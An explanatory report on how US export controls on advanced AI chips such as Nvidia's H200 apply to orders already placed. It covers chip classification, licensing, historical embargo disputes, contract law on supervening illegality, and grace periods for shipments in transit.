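# Enforcing AI Chip Export Controls When Orders Are Already Placed and Few Firms Make the Chips

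## What the controls cover and how an AI chip reaches its buyer

Export controls are laws that make a seller obtain government permission before sending certain goods or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, chiefly to keep the most capable chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a US Commerce Department agency, writes and enforces these rules. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover machine tools, encryption software and many other goods. BIS justified its first rule on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), by arguing that China's government was putting vast resources into its armed forces and drawing civilian technology into the effort.

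Two Californian companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the chips in dispute. The running example here is Nvidia's H200. Reuters's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* ranks it among the company's more advanced chips "but not top-of-the-line". The US government has recently let Nvidia sell the H200 to Chinese companies under license.

### From the order to the data center

Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States and elsewhere and pay other firms for nearly all the physical work of making them, so a single sale involves a series of orders. The buyer is typically a cloud company, an AI developer or a government-backed data center project. Small buyers order finished servers from a server maker, while the largest negotiate volumes directly with the chip designer and have a server maker build the machines. The designer orders wafers, memory and packaging from its suppliers,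 often before the final buyer has signed anything, because the later steps take months.

Next, a foundry (a firm that fabricates chips for other companies to sell) prints the circuit layer by layer onto a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimeters across. Nvidia and AMD both use Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which does most of this work in Taiwan and some in Arizona. The H200's processor, at about 814 square millimeters, is close to the largest the printing equipment can produce, so a wafer holds only about sixty, and defects spoil some of those.

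Meanwhile, other factories make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. An H200 carries six stacks. Three companies supply almost all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American firm that makes most of its memory in Asia.

The packager mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries the wiring between them, then fixes the assembly to a base that can be attached to a circuit board. TSMC also does much of this work in Taiwan. Some of it goes to firms that package and test finished chips for others, which both the industry and the EAR call outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs). The major ones are ASE of Taiwan and Amkor, an American company with most of its plants in Asia. In one of its rules on foreign-made goods, the Bureau of Industry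 and Security counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of producing a chip, along with fabrication of the wafer.

A packaged H200 still can't be used on its own. Contract manufacturers, including the Taiwanese firms Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build it into a server, usually eight to a server, with ordinary processors, network cards and cooling. They assemble the servers in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and several other countries. The American companies Dell and Super Micro sell many of them under their own names. A freight carrier then takes the servers to the buyer or to a distributor, and the data center's operator installs them and connects them to power, cooling and a network. The operator may use the chips itself or rent out their computing power to customers who never see the hardware, an arrangement known in the rules as remote access.

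The design and much of the selling happen in the United States, while most of the fabrication, memory production and packaging happens in East Asia. A chip that an American company designed can travel from a Taiwanese factory to a data center in Singapore without entering the United States. US law still applies, because the foreign direct product rule brings foreign-made goods under the EAR when their makers used US technology.

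### Which chips the rules cover

BIS classifies controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Some other ECCNs have a paragraph ending in ".z" so that the AI chip controls still cover products classified there, such as certain servers with encryption functions. HBM has had its own entry, 3A090.c, since December 2024.

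The main test for a chip is total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to ECCN 3A090 give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist mostly of this step repeated. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number, and the formula includes it because a chip does more work per operation on 16-bit numbers than on 8-bit numbers.

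The H200, in the version that Nvidia sells for eight-chip servers, has a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the data, which doubles the apparent speed. BIS counts only the speed without skipping, which is 989.5 trillion. Each multiply-accumulate is two operations, so MacTOPS is half of that, 494.75, and TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. On 32-bit numbers it performs only about 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP near 2,100, but the highest TPP is the one that counts.

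TechCrunch independently estimated that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The H100 is the H200's predecessor, with the same processor and less memory. The estimate is close to the 758 chips found by dividing 12 million by 15,832, the TPP of each chip.

A data center chip falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, if its TPP is at least 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance density (TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The H200's performance density is about 19.

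The density test dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its 2022 controls. Those controls had tested both how fast a chip computed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so designers could stay legal by slowing the connections. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), BIS dropped the connection speed from the test and added density to stop buyers from purchasing a larger number of smaller chips instead. BIS (2023) also presented the change as a simplification. Commenters had complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the first rule. BIS disagreed but rewrote the text of 3A090 to make the calculation easier.

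TPP measures only arithmetic performance. A chip running a large model often has to wait for data, and then its memory speed matters more. When BIS relaxed its policy on some sales to China in January 2026, it therefore required both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that meet these limits. The H200 is well under both, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's published figures imply a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second for the MI325X, so it only just qualifies.

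According to the EAR text on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade regulations, license applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment. One eight-chip H200 server has a total TPP of 126,656.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The controls apply to three kinds of event, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines in the EAR. An export is a shipment out of the United States in any manner. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

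If Super Micro sends a server from California to a cloud company in Singapore, that is an export. If the cloud company ships it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if the Malaysian recipient sells it to another buyer in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. Each event may need its own license. An export that only passes through Singapore on its way to China counts as an export to China. A change of end use alone also counts as an in-country transfer, even if the server never moves.

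The January 2026 policy that relaxed controls on H200 sales to China covers only exports from the United States. BIS kept its old policy of refusing almost all reexports, including shipments that start from a factory abroad. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of the chips before they leave the country. An H200 that TSMC packages in Taiwan therefore has to go to the United States before it can be shipped to a buyer in China.

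None of the three definitions mentions signing a contract, paying a deposit or reserving factory capacity.

### Who needs a license, and how BIS decides

The party that ships the goods or changes their use has to apply for a license. For a sale of H200s to a Chinese company, that is normally Nvidia. For an in-country transfer, it may be the data center that holds the chips.

Whether a chip export needs a license depends partly on the destination. Exporters need one for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Except for close US partners, they also need one for countries in Country Groups D:1 and D:4, two wider lists that include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule of November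 19, 2026 restored these country lists, which the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had replaced on paper with a worldwide requirement. The same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of chips being diverted. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if the shipper files reports. The exemption for the United Arab Emirates covers only transactions among certain preapproved entities, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

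Suppliers also need a license to ship chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the control by opening a subsidiary in Ireland. Some requirements depend on what the recipient will do with the chips, such as supplying a large amount of remote computing power to Chinese companies. None of these requirements apply to a German company that buys H200s for its own use in Germany, so its supplier can ship without a license.

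The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a license review policy for each kind of case, which tells applicants how it will approach their request. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from refusal and the applicant has to show why its transaction deserves an exception. This is not formally a ban, but it works as one for most sellers. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other agencies that examine applications start with no set answer and judge the particular chips, buyer and safeguards. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of approval for most destinations outside D:5 and Macau, while keeping a presumption of denial for China.

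When the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, it estimated that it would receive 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. Applicants that neither certify that they meet the new policy's conditions nor commit to meeting them before export still face a presumption of denial. According to Reuters, citing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though deliveries may be fewer.

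### The rules in order

BIS has revised the controls often enough that the date of a shipment can matter as much as its contents. The main rules, by date of release or publication, are these:

- October 7, 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security released the first controls on advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them.
- October 25, 2023: the Bureau of Industry and Security published the density test, a longer country list and the rule on companies with Chinese parents.
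- December 5, 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought in, among other things, the control on HBM.
- January 15, 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, set out worldwide licensing that BIS never enforced.
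- January 16, 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and OSATs new procedures for checking the chips they handle.
- January 15, 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case review for exports of the H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau.
- November 19, 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security put its rule on remote access into force and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

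A buyer commits at the start of production, when it places an order and the designer reserves wafers, memory and packaging to fill it. The license requirement applies near the end, when someone ships the finished goods or changes who uses them or for what purpose. If BIS changes the rules in the months between, the change can affect an order already placed.

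## Why a control applies at shipment, and what happens to earlier contracts

BIS looks at the date a chip ships and gives very little weight to the order date. A cloud company that ordered H200 servers in March for delivery in October needs the October rules to permit the shipment, whatever the rules were when it signed the contract and paid a deposit.

### What needs a license

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers are all events that happen to goods. The definition of an export in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* requires "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A February 2026 copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile has the same wording.

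Congress used nearly the same definition in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute that gives BIS its authority, and told the President to control the same three kinds of event. The act also allowed controls on some activities of US persons, which BIS has used mainly against foreign weapons programs and advanced chip factories in China. An agreement to sell an AI chip is not one of these events or activities.

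Nvidia can therefore lawfully sign a contract to sell H200s to a Chinese company before it has a license, as long as both sides mean to wait for one. An order usually has to come first, because the license applicant must tell BIS who is buying the chips and how many. But the contract does not authorize shipment. BIS can also suspend or revoke a license after granting it, and General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), forbids a seller to rely on the license after receiving notice that BIS has done so.

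The definition of an export also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so an engineer who gives a visiting foreign customer controlled design files during sales talks has already made an export. Ordinary sales literature doesn't raise this problem, because the EAR don't cover published information.

### How a company can break the law before anything ships

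Part 764 of the EAR, BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, lists the violations, several of which can occur without a shipment. Nobody may solicit or attempt an illegal export, conspire to make one, or act with intent to evade the rules. The broadest ban is on ordering, buying, selling, financing, transporting or storing an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended to occur in connection with it. Negotiating to help with any of these activities is also a violation.

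BIS restates this ban in General Prohibition Ten. The ban also applies to foreigners. In a provision on Libya, *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported*, BIS notes that "no person" includes a third party outside the United States.

Suppose a server maker and a Chinese company agree to send H200 servers to Malaysia and then move them to Shenzhen without a license. They have conspired to violate the EAR as soon as they agree, and a bank that knows about the plan and finances the purchase also violates it. If the same two companies instead sign a contract that says "no delivery without a license" and mean it, they have done nothing wrong, because the violation depends on what they know and intend.

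Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS tells companies to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances suggesting that the goods are headed for an improper use, user or destination. A new trading company that orders 2,000 H200s, has no data center and wants delivery to a freight forwarder would raise several red flags. Selling to it is risky even if nobody at the seller has heard of a plan to smuggle the chips.

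A company's statements to BIS also stay in effect after it makes them. If Nvidia writes in a license application that the buyer will use the chips in its own data center, and the buyer later mentions a plan to resell half of them, Nvidia must notify BIS in writing immediately.

A court can punish a willful violation with a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in exports of goods subject to the EAR and can cancel its outstanding licenses. A denial order can be worse than a fine for a firm that depends on American parts.

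### The 1982 pipeline embargo

The best-known clash between US export controls and existing contracts concerned a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. American and European companies had already signed contracts to supply equipment for it when Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981 to suppress the trade union Solidarity. The Reagan administration blamed the Soviet Union and, on December 30, extended controls to equipment for transmitting oil and gas. This stopped General Electric from exporting patented rotors that European manufacturers needed for the pipeline's compressors (Congressional Research Service 1982).

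European factories could still build some of the equipment, so in June 1982 President Reagan extended the embargo to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies working under American technology licenses. One such subsidiary, Dresser (France), had agreed to supply 21 compressors using technology it had licensed in 1976 from its parent, Dresser Industries of Dallas.

According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), the French government then ordered Dresser (France) to deliver, and on August 26 the company shipped three compressors to Riga, in the Soviet Union. Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order denying Dresser (France) all US export privileges. A hearing commissioner granted it the same day and narrowed it to oil and gas equipment twelve days later. By early October he had issued similar orders against Nuovo Pignone of Italy,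 John Brown of Scotland, and AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann of West Germany.

Dresser argued in a US court that the controls were retroactive. It claimed that the United States had never before tried to regulate foreign companies' exports of goods made with American technology when the technology had left the country before the control existed and the recipient had not promised to obey later controls. It also argued that it couldn't be punished for obeying the French government. The administration replied that Dresser (France) had encouraged the French order and hadn't shown that it tried to avoid it. The judge refused to block the denial order while the case continued.

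The European Communities, in *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), called the extension unlawful under international law and objected to its effect on contracts that companies were already performing. Richard Lesher, the head of the US Chamber of Commerce, also criticized the controls, calling them unilateral, extraterritorial and retroactive, according to another Congressional Research Service (1982) report. The administration lifted the controls on November 13, 1982, before an American court had finally ruled on Dresser's arguments.

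The retroactivity complaint applies at least as well to chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can cover a Taiwanese foundry's output because of American machines it bought years before BIS wrote the control.

### A Dutch court orders delivery

The June 1982 extension also affected Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American corporation. According to Quimbee's brief of *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.*, the French company Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles (CEP) offered to buy 2,400 strings of geophones, ground-vibration sensors used to search for oil and gas. Sensor accepted terms of delivery that named the Soviet Union. Some weeks later it told CEP that it couldn't deliver because it had to respect the American embargo. CEP asked the District Court in The Hague to order delivery, and the court did so on September 17, 1982.

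The court first decided that Dutch law governed the contract, because the parties hadn't chosen another law and the seller was Dutch. The American embargo could therefore matter only if international law allowed the United States to regulate a Dutch company's sale, or if Dutch law required the court to respect the American rule anyway. The published report (1992) lists the grounds the court considered for each.

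The court held that the United States couldn't claim authority over Sensor by nationality, even though American shareholders controlled it, because Sensor was incorporated under Dutch law and a 1956 treaty between the two countries gave a company the nationality of the country where it was incorporated. A state may also regulate conduct abroad that threatens its own security or similar vital interests, but the court didn't think an embargo meant to pressure the Soviet Union qualified. It also found that selling Dutch geophones to a French buyer for use in the Soviet Union had no direct effect inside the United States.

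Dutch courts could sometimes give effect to another country's mandatory rules if the contract had a close enough connection with that country. The court found no such connection here, so Sensor had to deliver even though its parent's government had forbidden the delivery.

Sensor risked the same kind of denial order that Dresser (France) had received if it delivered, and it would be defying a Dutch judge if it obeyed the US embargo. The conflict was short because the embargo ended eight weeks after the ruling. But the two disputes suggest that a foreign seller's home court can order it to perform its contract, and that the order may not protect it from US penalties.

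A chip buyer would probably have a weaker case than CEP had. Sensor was a Dutch seller with a French buyer and goods that had little to do with the United States. Nvidia is an American company, it designs the H200 largely in the United States, and the January 2026 policy requires H200s for China to ship from there. Under the Rome I Regulation, which now decides which law governs most commercial contracts in EU courts, a court may give effect to rules that make performance unlawful in the country where the seller has to perform. The court could therefore apply the US ban to a delivery due in California. It couldn't do so on this basis if delivery were due in Taiwan, but it could still treat the ban as a fact when deciding whether to excuse the seller.

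The closest equivalent today to Sensor's situation is probably in China. Since 2021, Chinese rules have let the Ministry of Commerce forbid compliance with foreign laws that it considers improper, and Chinese companies can sue those who comply anyway. A supplier with factories or customers in China may then have to risk either a Chinese judgment or a US denial order.

### Contract sanctity, from 1985 to 2018

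Three years after the pipeline dispute, Congress gave signed contracts some protection, which lawyers call contract sanctity. The *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985* added section 6(m) to the Export Administration Act, the statute that then governed export controls. The section barred the President from prohibiting or curtailing an export or reexport if the seller was performing a contract made before the President reported to Congress that he intended to impose the control, or if the seller already held a license or other authorization.

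The protection had an exception for emergencies. The President could break existing contracts after certifying to Congress that a "breach of the peace" posed a serious and direct threat to US strategic interests, that breaking the contracts would help remedy it, and that the controls would last only as long as the threat did. He could also ask Congress to pass a law authorizing controls without these limits. The protection did not cover controls in force before the Act.

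Section 6(m) also covered only controls that the government imposed for foreign policy reasons. Section 5 of the Act covered national security controls and gave contracts no such protection. The distinction mattered in 1982 because both sides in the Dresser case treated the pipeline embargo as a foreign policy control.

John Roberts (1985), then a White House lawyer and now Chief Justice, advised the White House counsel in *Enrolled Bill S. 883* that the new limits applied only to controls under this Act. The President could therefore still impose controls under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows economic measures in a declared emergency. In a memo from the same week, the Office of Management and Budget called the clause more restrictive than the administration had hoped, but considered "breach of the peace" broad enough to let the President break contracts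 when strategic interests were at risk.

The Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001, and presidents kept the export regulations in force under IEEPA for the next 17 years. By Roberts's reasoning, section 6(m) didn't limit new controls during that period. In 2018 Congress repealed most of the old Act, including section 6(m), and put nothing like it in ECRA. ECRA contains a policy statement that the control system should be predictable, but an exporter can't use it to get a shipment released.

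The regulations retain a limited form of the old principle. According to the EAR text on CustomsMobile in July 2026, BIS keeps a list of "contract sanctity dates" for certain controls on countries such as North Korea and Syria. An exporter with a contract older than the relevant date can send BIS evidence of it with a license application, and BIS decides whether the date applies. That decision can affect how BIS judges the application, but the exporter still needs a license.

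Section 6(m) might not have helped a buyer of AI chips anyway. A seller could have argued that the protection applied, because BIS lists regional stability as a reason for control in ECCN 3A090 and used to report regional stability controls to Congress as foreign policy controls. But BIS has justified its chip rules largely by citing China's military, and the government could have avoided the clause by issuing the same rules under the national security section.

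### Who pays when a shipment becomes illegal

BIS doesn't compensate anyone for a blocked sale, so the buyer and seller divide the loss under their contract and the national law that governs it. Lawyers call it supervening illegality when a deal that was legal at signing becomes illegal before delivery. Most legal systems then excuse the seller from paying damages, though the conditions vary.

In the United States, the main rule is section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which nearly every state has adopted. It excuses a seller that fails to deliver because it complied in good faith with a government regulation, even if the regulation later proves invalid. The seller must notify the buyer and, if it can still make some deliveries, divide them fairly among its customers. According to the official comment, the excuse fails if the seller had taken on the risk of government interference.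 Under the UN convention on international sales, which the United States, China and Singapore have all joined, the excuse similarly depends partly on whether the seller could reasonably have been expected to take the obstacle into account at signing.

This limit could matter a lot for chips, because after all the revisions to the controls since 2022, Nvidia would struggle to convince a judge that a new one in 2026 came as a surprise. A careful seller therefore includes a contract term that excuses it from delivering, instead of relying on the general law.

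One common tool is a force majeure clause, which suspends or ends a party's duties when an event beyond its control prevents performance. The International Chamber of Commerce's standard version, last revised in 2020, lists compliance with a law or government order among these events. The clause presumes that a listed event was beyond the party's control and not reasonably foreseeable at signing, unless the other party proves otherwise. The party invoking the clause still has to show that it couldn't reasonably have avoided the effects. If the obstacle lasts more than 120 days, either side can end the contract, and a party that has benefited from the other's performance has to pay for that benefit.

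Sellers also use export compliance clauses, which typically make delivery conditional on any license the seller needs, let the seller cancel without liability if BIS refuses it, and commit the buyer to obey US rules on resale. Nvidia states in its product documents that its standard terms of sale apply unless the customer has signed an individual agreement. It rarely publishes its agreements with the largest buyers, so outsiders mostly don't know who would bear the loss on a very large order.

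A seller that doesn't make its contract conditional on getting an export license can owe damages if the license is refused. In *Peter Cassidy Seed v. Osuustukkukauppa* (1957), an English court made a Finnish seller of ants' eggs pay damages after it failed to get an export license. The seller had treated the license as a formality and promised delivery as soon as it arrived, and the judge read this as a promise to get one.

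Delivery terms also determine who must arrange export clearance. Under the standard trade term "ex works", the seller only makes the goods available at its own premises, and the buyer arranges clearance. A buyer that takes title on these terms can end up owning servers in a Taiwanese warehouse that it can't legally export. Most other standard terms leave export clearance to the seller.

A foreign court may also refuse to accept a US control as an excuse for not performing a contract. Tehran Bureau's *Dutch court finds "force majeure" argument inadmissible* describes a 2017 contract under which Pipe Survey International, a Dutch company, was to inspect pipelines in Iran. The company suspended the work after the United States reinstated sanctions in 2018, and in 2020 a Rotterdam court ruled that the sanctions alone weren't force majeure. The court relied on the EU Blocking Regulation, which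 forbids EU companies to comply with certain American laws. The ban also covers indirect compliance through subsidiaries, according to WorldECR's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2020). But it applies only to the laws listed in the regulation's annex, which don't include the EAR, so a Dutch buyer of AI chips couldn't use the regulation against its supplier.

Excusing the seller from damages doesn't settle who keeps an advance payment. The classic English case is *Fibrosa* (1942). In July 1939 a Polish company ordered machines from a manufacturer in Leeds and paid £1,000 in advance. Germany then occupied Poland, and the sale became illegal. The House of Lords ordered the manufacturer to return the whole amount because the buyer had received nothing, even though the manufacturer had already spent money on the machines. Parliament changed the law in 1943 so that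 courts could let a seller keep part of an advance payment to cover its expenses.

On that reasoning, a seller of H200s has a weak claim to keep a deposit while other customers are waiting for the same chip. The claim would be stronger for a chip made for one market, such as the H20, which Nvidia designed for China and lost billions of dollars on when the rules changed. But the contract can override this. If Nvidia requires full, nonrefundable payment in advance, as it reportedly did for some H200 sales to China, the buyer carries most of the risk.

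Even a full refund may leave the buyer with a large loss. A Malaysian cloud company that gets its deposit back still has a half-built data center, a power contract and perhaps a loan that it planned to repay by renting out the chips. Contracts between businesses usually exclude claims for these losses.

### Whether old contracts should count

Supporters of protecting existing contracts argue mainly that if the US government can cancel any order before delivery, foreign buyers have a reason to choose another supplier or remove American parts from their products. Congress accepted this concern in 1985, when it found that uncertainty about controls hurt American business. It required the President to weigh a foreign policy control's effect on the country's reputation as a supplier before imposing it. The Office of Management and Budget's memo described a perception that recent controls had made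 US exporters "unreliable suppliers".

There is also a fairness argument. A company that followed every rule when it signed has done nothing to deserve the loss, and it often can't undo its own commitments to builders, lenders and customers. Dresser made this kind of complaint because its French subsidiary had licensed the technology six years earlier without promising to obey future controls.

The main argument against exempting earlier contracts is that buyers would order ahead of every rule. Under a law like section 6(m), a Chinese company that expected a new control could sign a contract for three years' supply of chips and receive them all after the control took effect. The 1985 Act would have made this easier, because it required the government to consult industry, Congress and allied governments before imposing a foreign policy control. Word would spread during the consultations, and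 contracts were exempt if signed before the President reported to Congress. Companies could also backdate contracts, or sign loose framework agreements and fill in the quantities later, and BIS would have to work out which ones were real.

The case against protecting old contracts is stronger for AI chips. Buyers place large orders many months ahead, so protecting those orders could delay much of a control's effect by a year or more, and a chip loses much of its military and commercial value in that time. The pipeline embargo was meant to delay a construction project, and the United States gave it up within a year, after a bitter dispute with its allies. The chip controls are meant to limit China's computing power, so every chip shipped under an old contract weakens them.

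Applying controls to existing orders still makes suppliers less reliable, including for buyers in friendly countries whom the controls weren't meant to hurt. BIS reduces this harm in some rules with savings clauses, which usually protect goods already in transit but not orders that haven't shipped. It could go further by considering the contract date when it reviews a license application, as it still does for a few older controls. BIS could then review each order and refuse any that looked like stockpiling, but it would have to trust documents that two cooperating companies can easily backdate.

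## Grace periods for shipments already under way

A savings clause covers only goods already in transit on a set date. BIS can be more generous by publishing a rule and requiring compliance weeks or months later. Sellers can then keep shipping until the compliance date, including goods ordered after BIS announced the rule.

### Reading a savings clause

BIS uses nearly the same sentence in rule after rule to cover shipments already under way. When a new rule ends an item's eligibility for export without a license or under a license exception, the item may continue under the old terms if it was "en route aboard a carrier to a port of export" on a set date, "pursuant to actual orders" for a foreign destination. The seller needs a license for anything it hasn't exported by a second date.

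The words "removed from eligibility" limit the clause to goods that the seller could lawfully have sent the day before. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024) describes the same limit in a clause from spring 2024, when BIS corrected its chip controls. Such a clause does not cover a server bound for a Chinese company if the shipment already needed a license.

The requirement that goods be "en route aboard a carrier" excludes the most goods. A Super Micro server that a trucking company is driving to San Francisco's airport qualifies, because the truck is a carrier and the airport is a port of export. A boxed and labeled server on Super Micro's loading dock probably doesn't qualify. Some older BIS clauses also covered goods "on dock for loading", but the chip rules leave those words out. A server that left the country before the cut-off date doesn't need the clause for that journey,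 because it was exported under the old rule, but a later shipment to another country would fall under the new one.

The requirement for "actual orders" stops a seller from loading unsold chips onto planes and finding customers later. A shipment to restock a distributor in Singapore might fail this test, even if it was in the air on the cutoff date.

Under the rule published on November 19, 2026, goods en route that day may proceed if the export, reexport or in-country transfer is complete within 30 days of publication, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the same limit. Thirty days from November 19 is Saturday, December 19. Federal Register deadlines that fall on a weekend or holiday normally move to the next working day, which here is Monday, December 21. The rule's 60-day comment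 period follows this pattern, since it would end on January 18, 2027, a federal holiday, and Morrison Foerster gives the deadline as January 19.

The meaning of "complete" is less clear. Goods that leave the United States by the deadline have already been exported, so they arguably satisfy the clause, but a cautious seller would plan for them to arrive by then. The difference rarely matters for AI servers, which usually travel by air and arrive within days. Thirty days is about right for a slow sea voyage, so the clause gives chip sellers more time than they need, though it covers few of their goods.

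### Goods that miss the cut-off

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company with no American parent has ordered fifty H200 servers from Super Micro under one contract. On November 19, 2026, ten are on a truck to the airport, ten are in a California warehouse, ten are half-assembled, and twenty have not been started, though the deposit on them is paid. The ten on the truck can leave without a license, but the other forty need one.

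BIS wrote a broader clause for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. In May 2020 BIS extended its controls to chips that foreign foundries made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. It exempted chips already in production on May 15 if the foundry delivered them within 120 days. TSMC stopped accepting new orders from Huawei but could keep delivering until September 14. The exemption spared TSMC from scrapping half-finished wafers and gave Huawei four more months of chips that it couldn't get elsewhere.

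The November 2026 rule gave foundries much less room. Three days after BIS released it, foundries faced a harder task in showing that a chip from a little-known designer is not a controlled AI chip. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put several shipments on hold while it checked them. A source quoted in the report said the rule also affected chips for phones and cars. TSMC had not confirmed this, and the number of shipments is unknown. But an en-route clause does not cover finished chips at a factory, so some delay would be unsurprising.

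### Transition terms since 2022

The table lists the main controls and the largest transition allowance in each. Several of the rules also had a savings clause for goods in transit.

| Measure | Announced | Took effect | What could still ship | Until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters to Nvidia and AMD | August 26, 2022 | Same day | For Nvidia, exports for H100 development, A100 support for US customers, and orders handled in Hong Kong | March 1, 2023 for A100 support; September 1, 2023 for Hong Kong |
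| First AI chip controls | October 7, 2022 | October 21, 2022, for chips | Chips that non-Chinese companies assembled, tested or distributed in China for use elsewhere | April 7, 2023 |
| Revised chip controls | October 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023; October 23 for Nvidia's main data center chips | Anything the 2022 controls allowed | The effective date |
| HBM controls | December 2, 2024 | Same day, with compliance from December 31 | HBM that previously needed no license | December 30, 2024 |
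| AI Diffusion Rule | January 13, 2025 | Compliance due from May 15, 2025, but BIS never enforced it | Anything the earlier controls allowed | No end date applied |
| Foundry checks | January 15, 2025 | January 16, 2025, with compliance from January 31 | Chips from designers with temporary "authorized" status | Designers had to apply for approval by December 31, 2026, after an extension |
| Letter to Nvidia on the H20 | April 9, 2025 | Same day | Nothing | None |
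| New policy on the H200 | January 13, 2026 | January 15, 2026 | The change loosened the controls, so no goods needed protection | None |
| Remote access rule | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | Goods en route on November 19 | December 21, 2026 |

BIS gave the AI industry about four months to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule and three days for the remote access rule. The foundry checks had the longest transition. BIS (2026) extended the deadline for chip designers to apply for approved status in April 2026, and applicants could then keep their temporary status for another 180 days.

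### The August 2022 letters

An "is informed" letter takes effect without advance notice. BIS tells a company that a named product now needs a license, and the requirement applies only to that company, starting when it receives the letter. BIS doesn't have to publish anything.

Nvidia received such a letter on August 26, 2022, six weeks before the first public controls on AI chips. From then on, it needed a license to send China, Hong Kong or Russia its A100 and H100 chips, systems containing them, or future chips of similar performance. The government said it wanted to address the risk of military use. Nvidia told investors on August 31 that about $400 million of expected sales to China that quarter were at risk. AMD received a similar letter covering its MI250 chip.

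Nvidia also warned that the letter could delay the H100, because some of the development work took place in China. The government then granted three exemptions, which Nvidia disclosed on September 1. Nvidia could make the exports it needed to continue developing the H100. It could also make exports to support American customers of the A100 until March 1, 2023, and fill A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 1, 2023.

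These exemptions let Nvidia continue its engineering and logistics work through China, but sales to Chinese buyers stopped at once, even for chips already ordered. A savings clause would have released the chips that were on their way to Chinese customers on August 26, but it would not have given Nvidia's engineers permission to continue their work.

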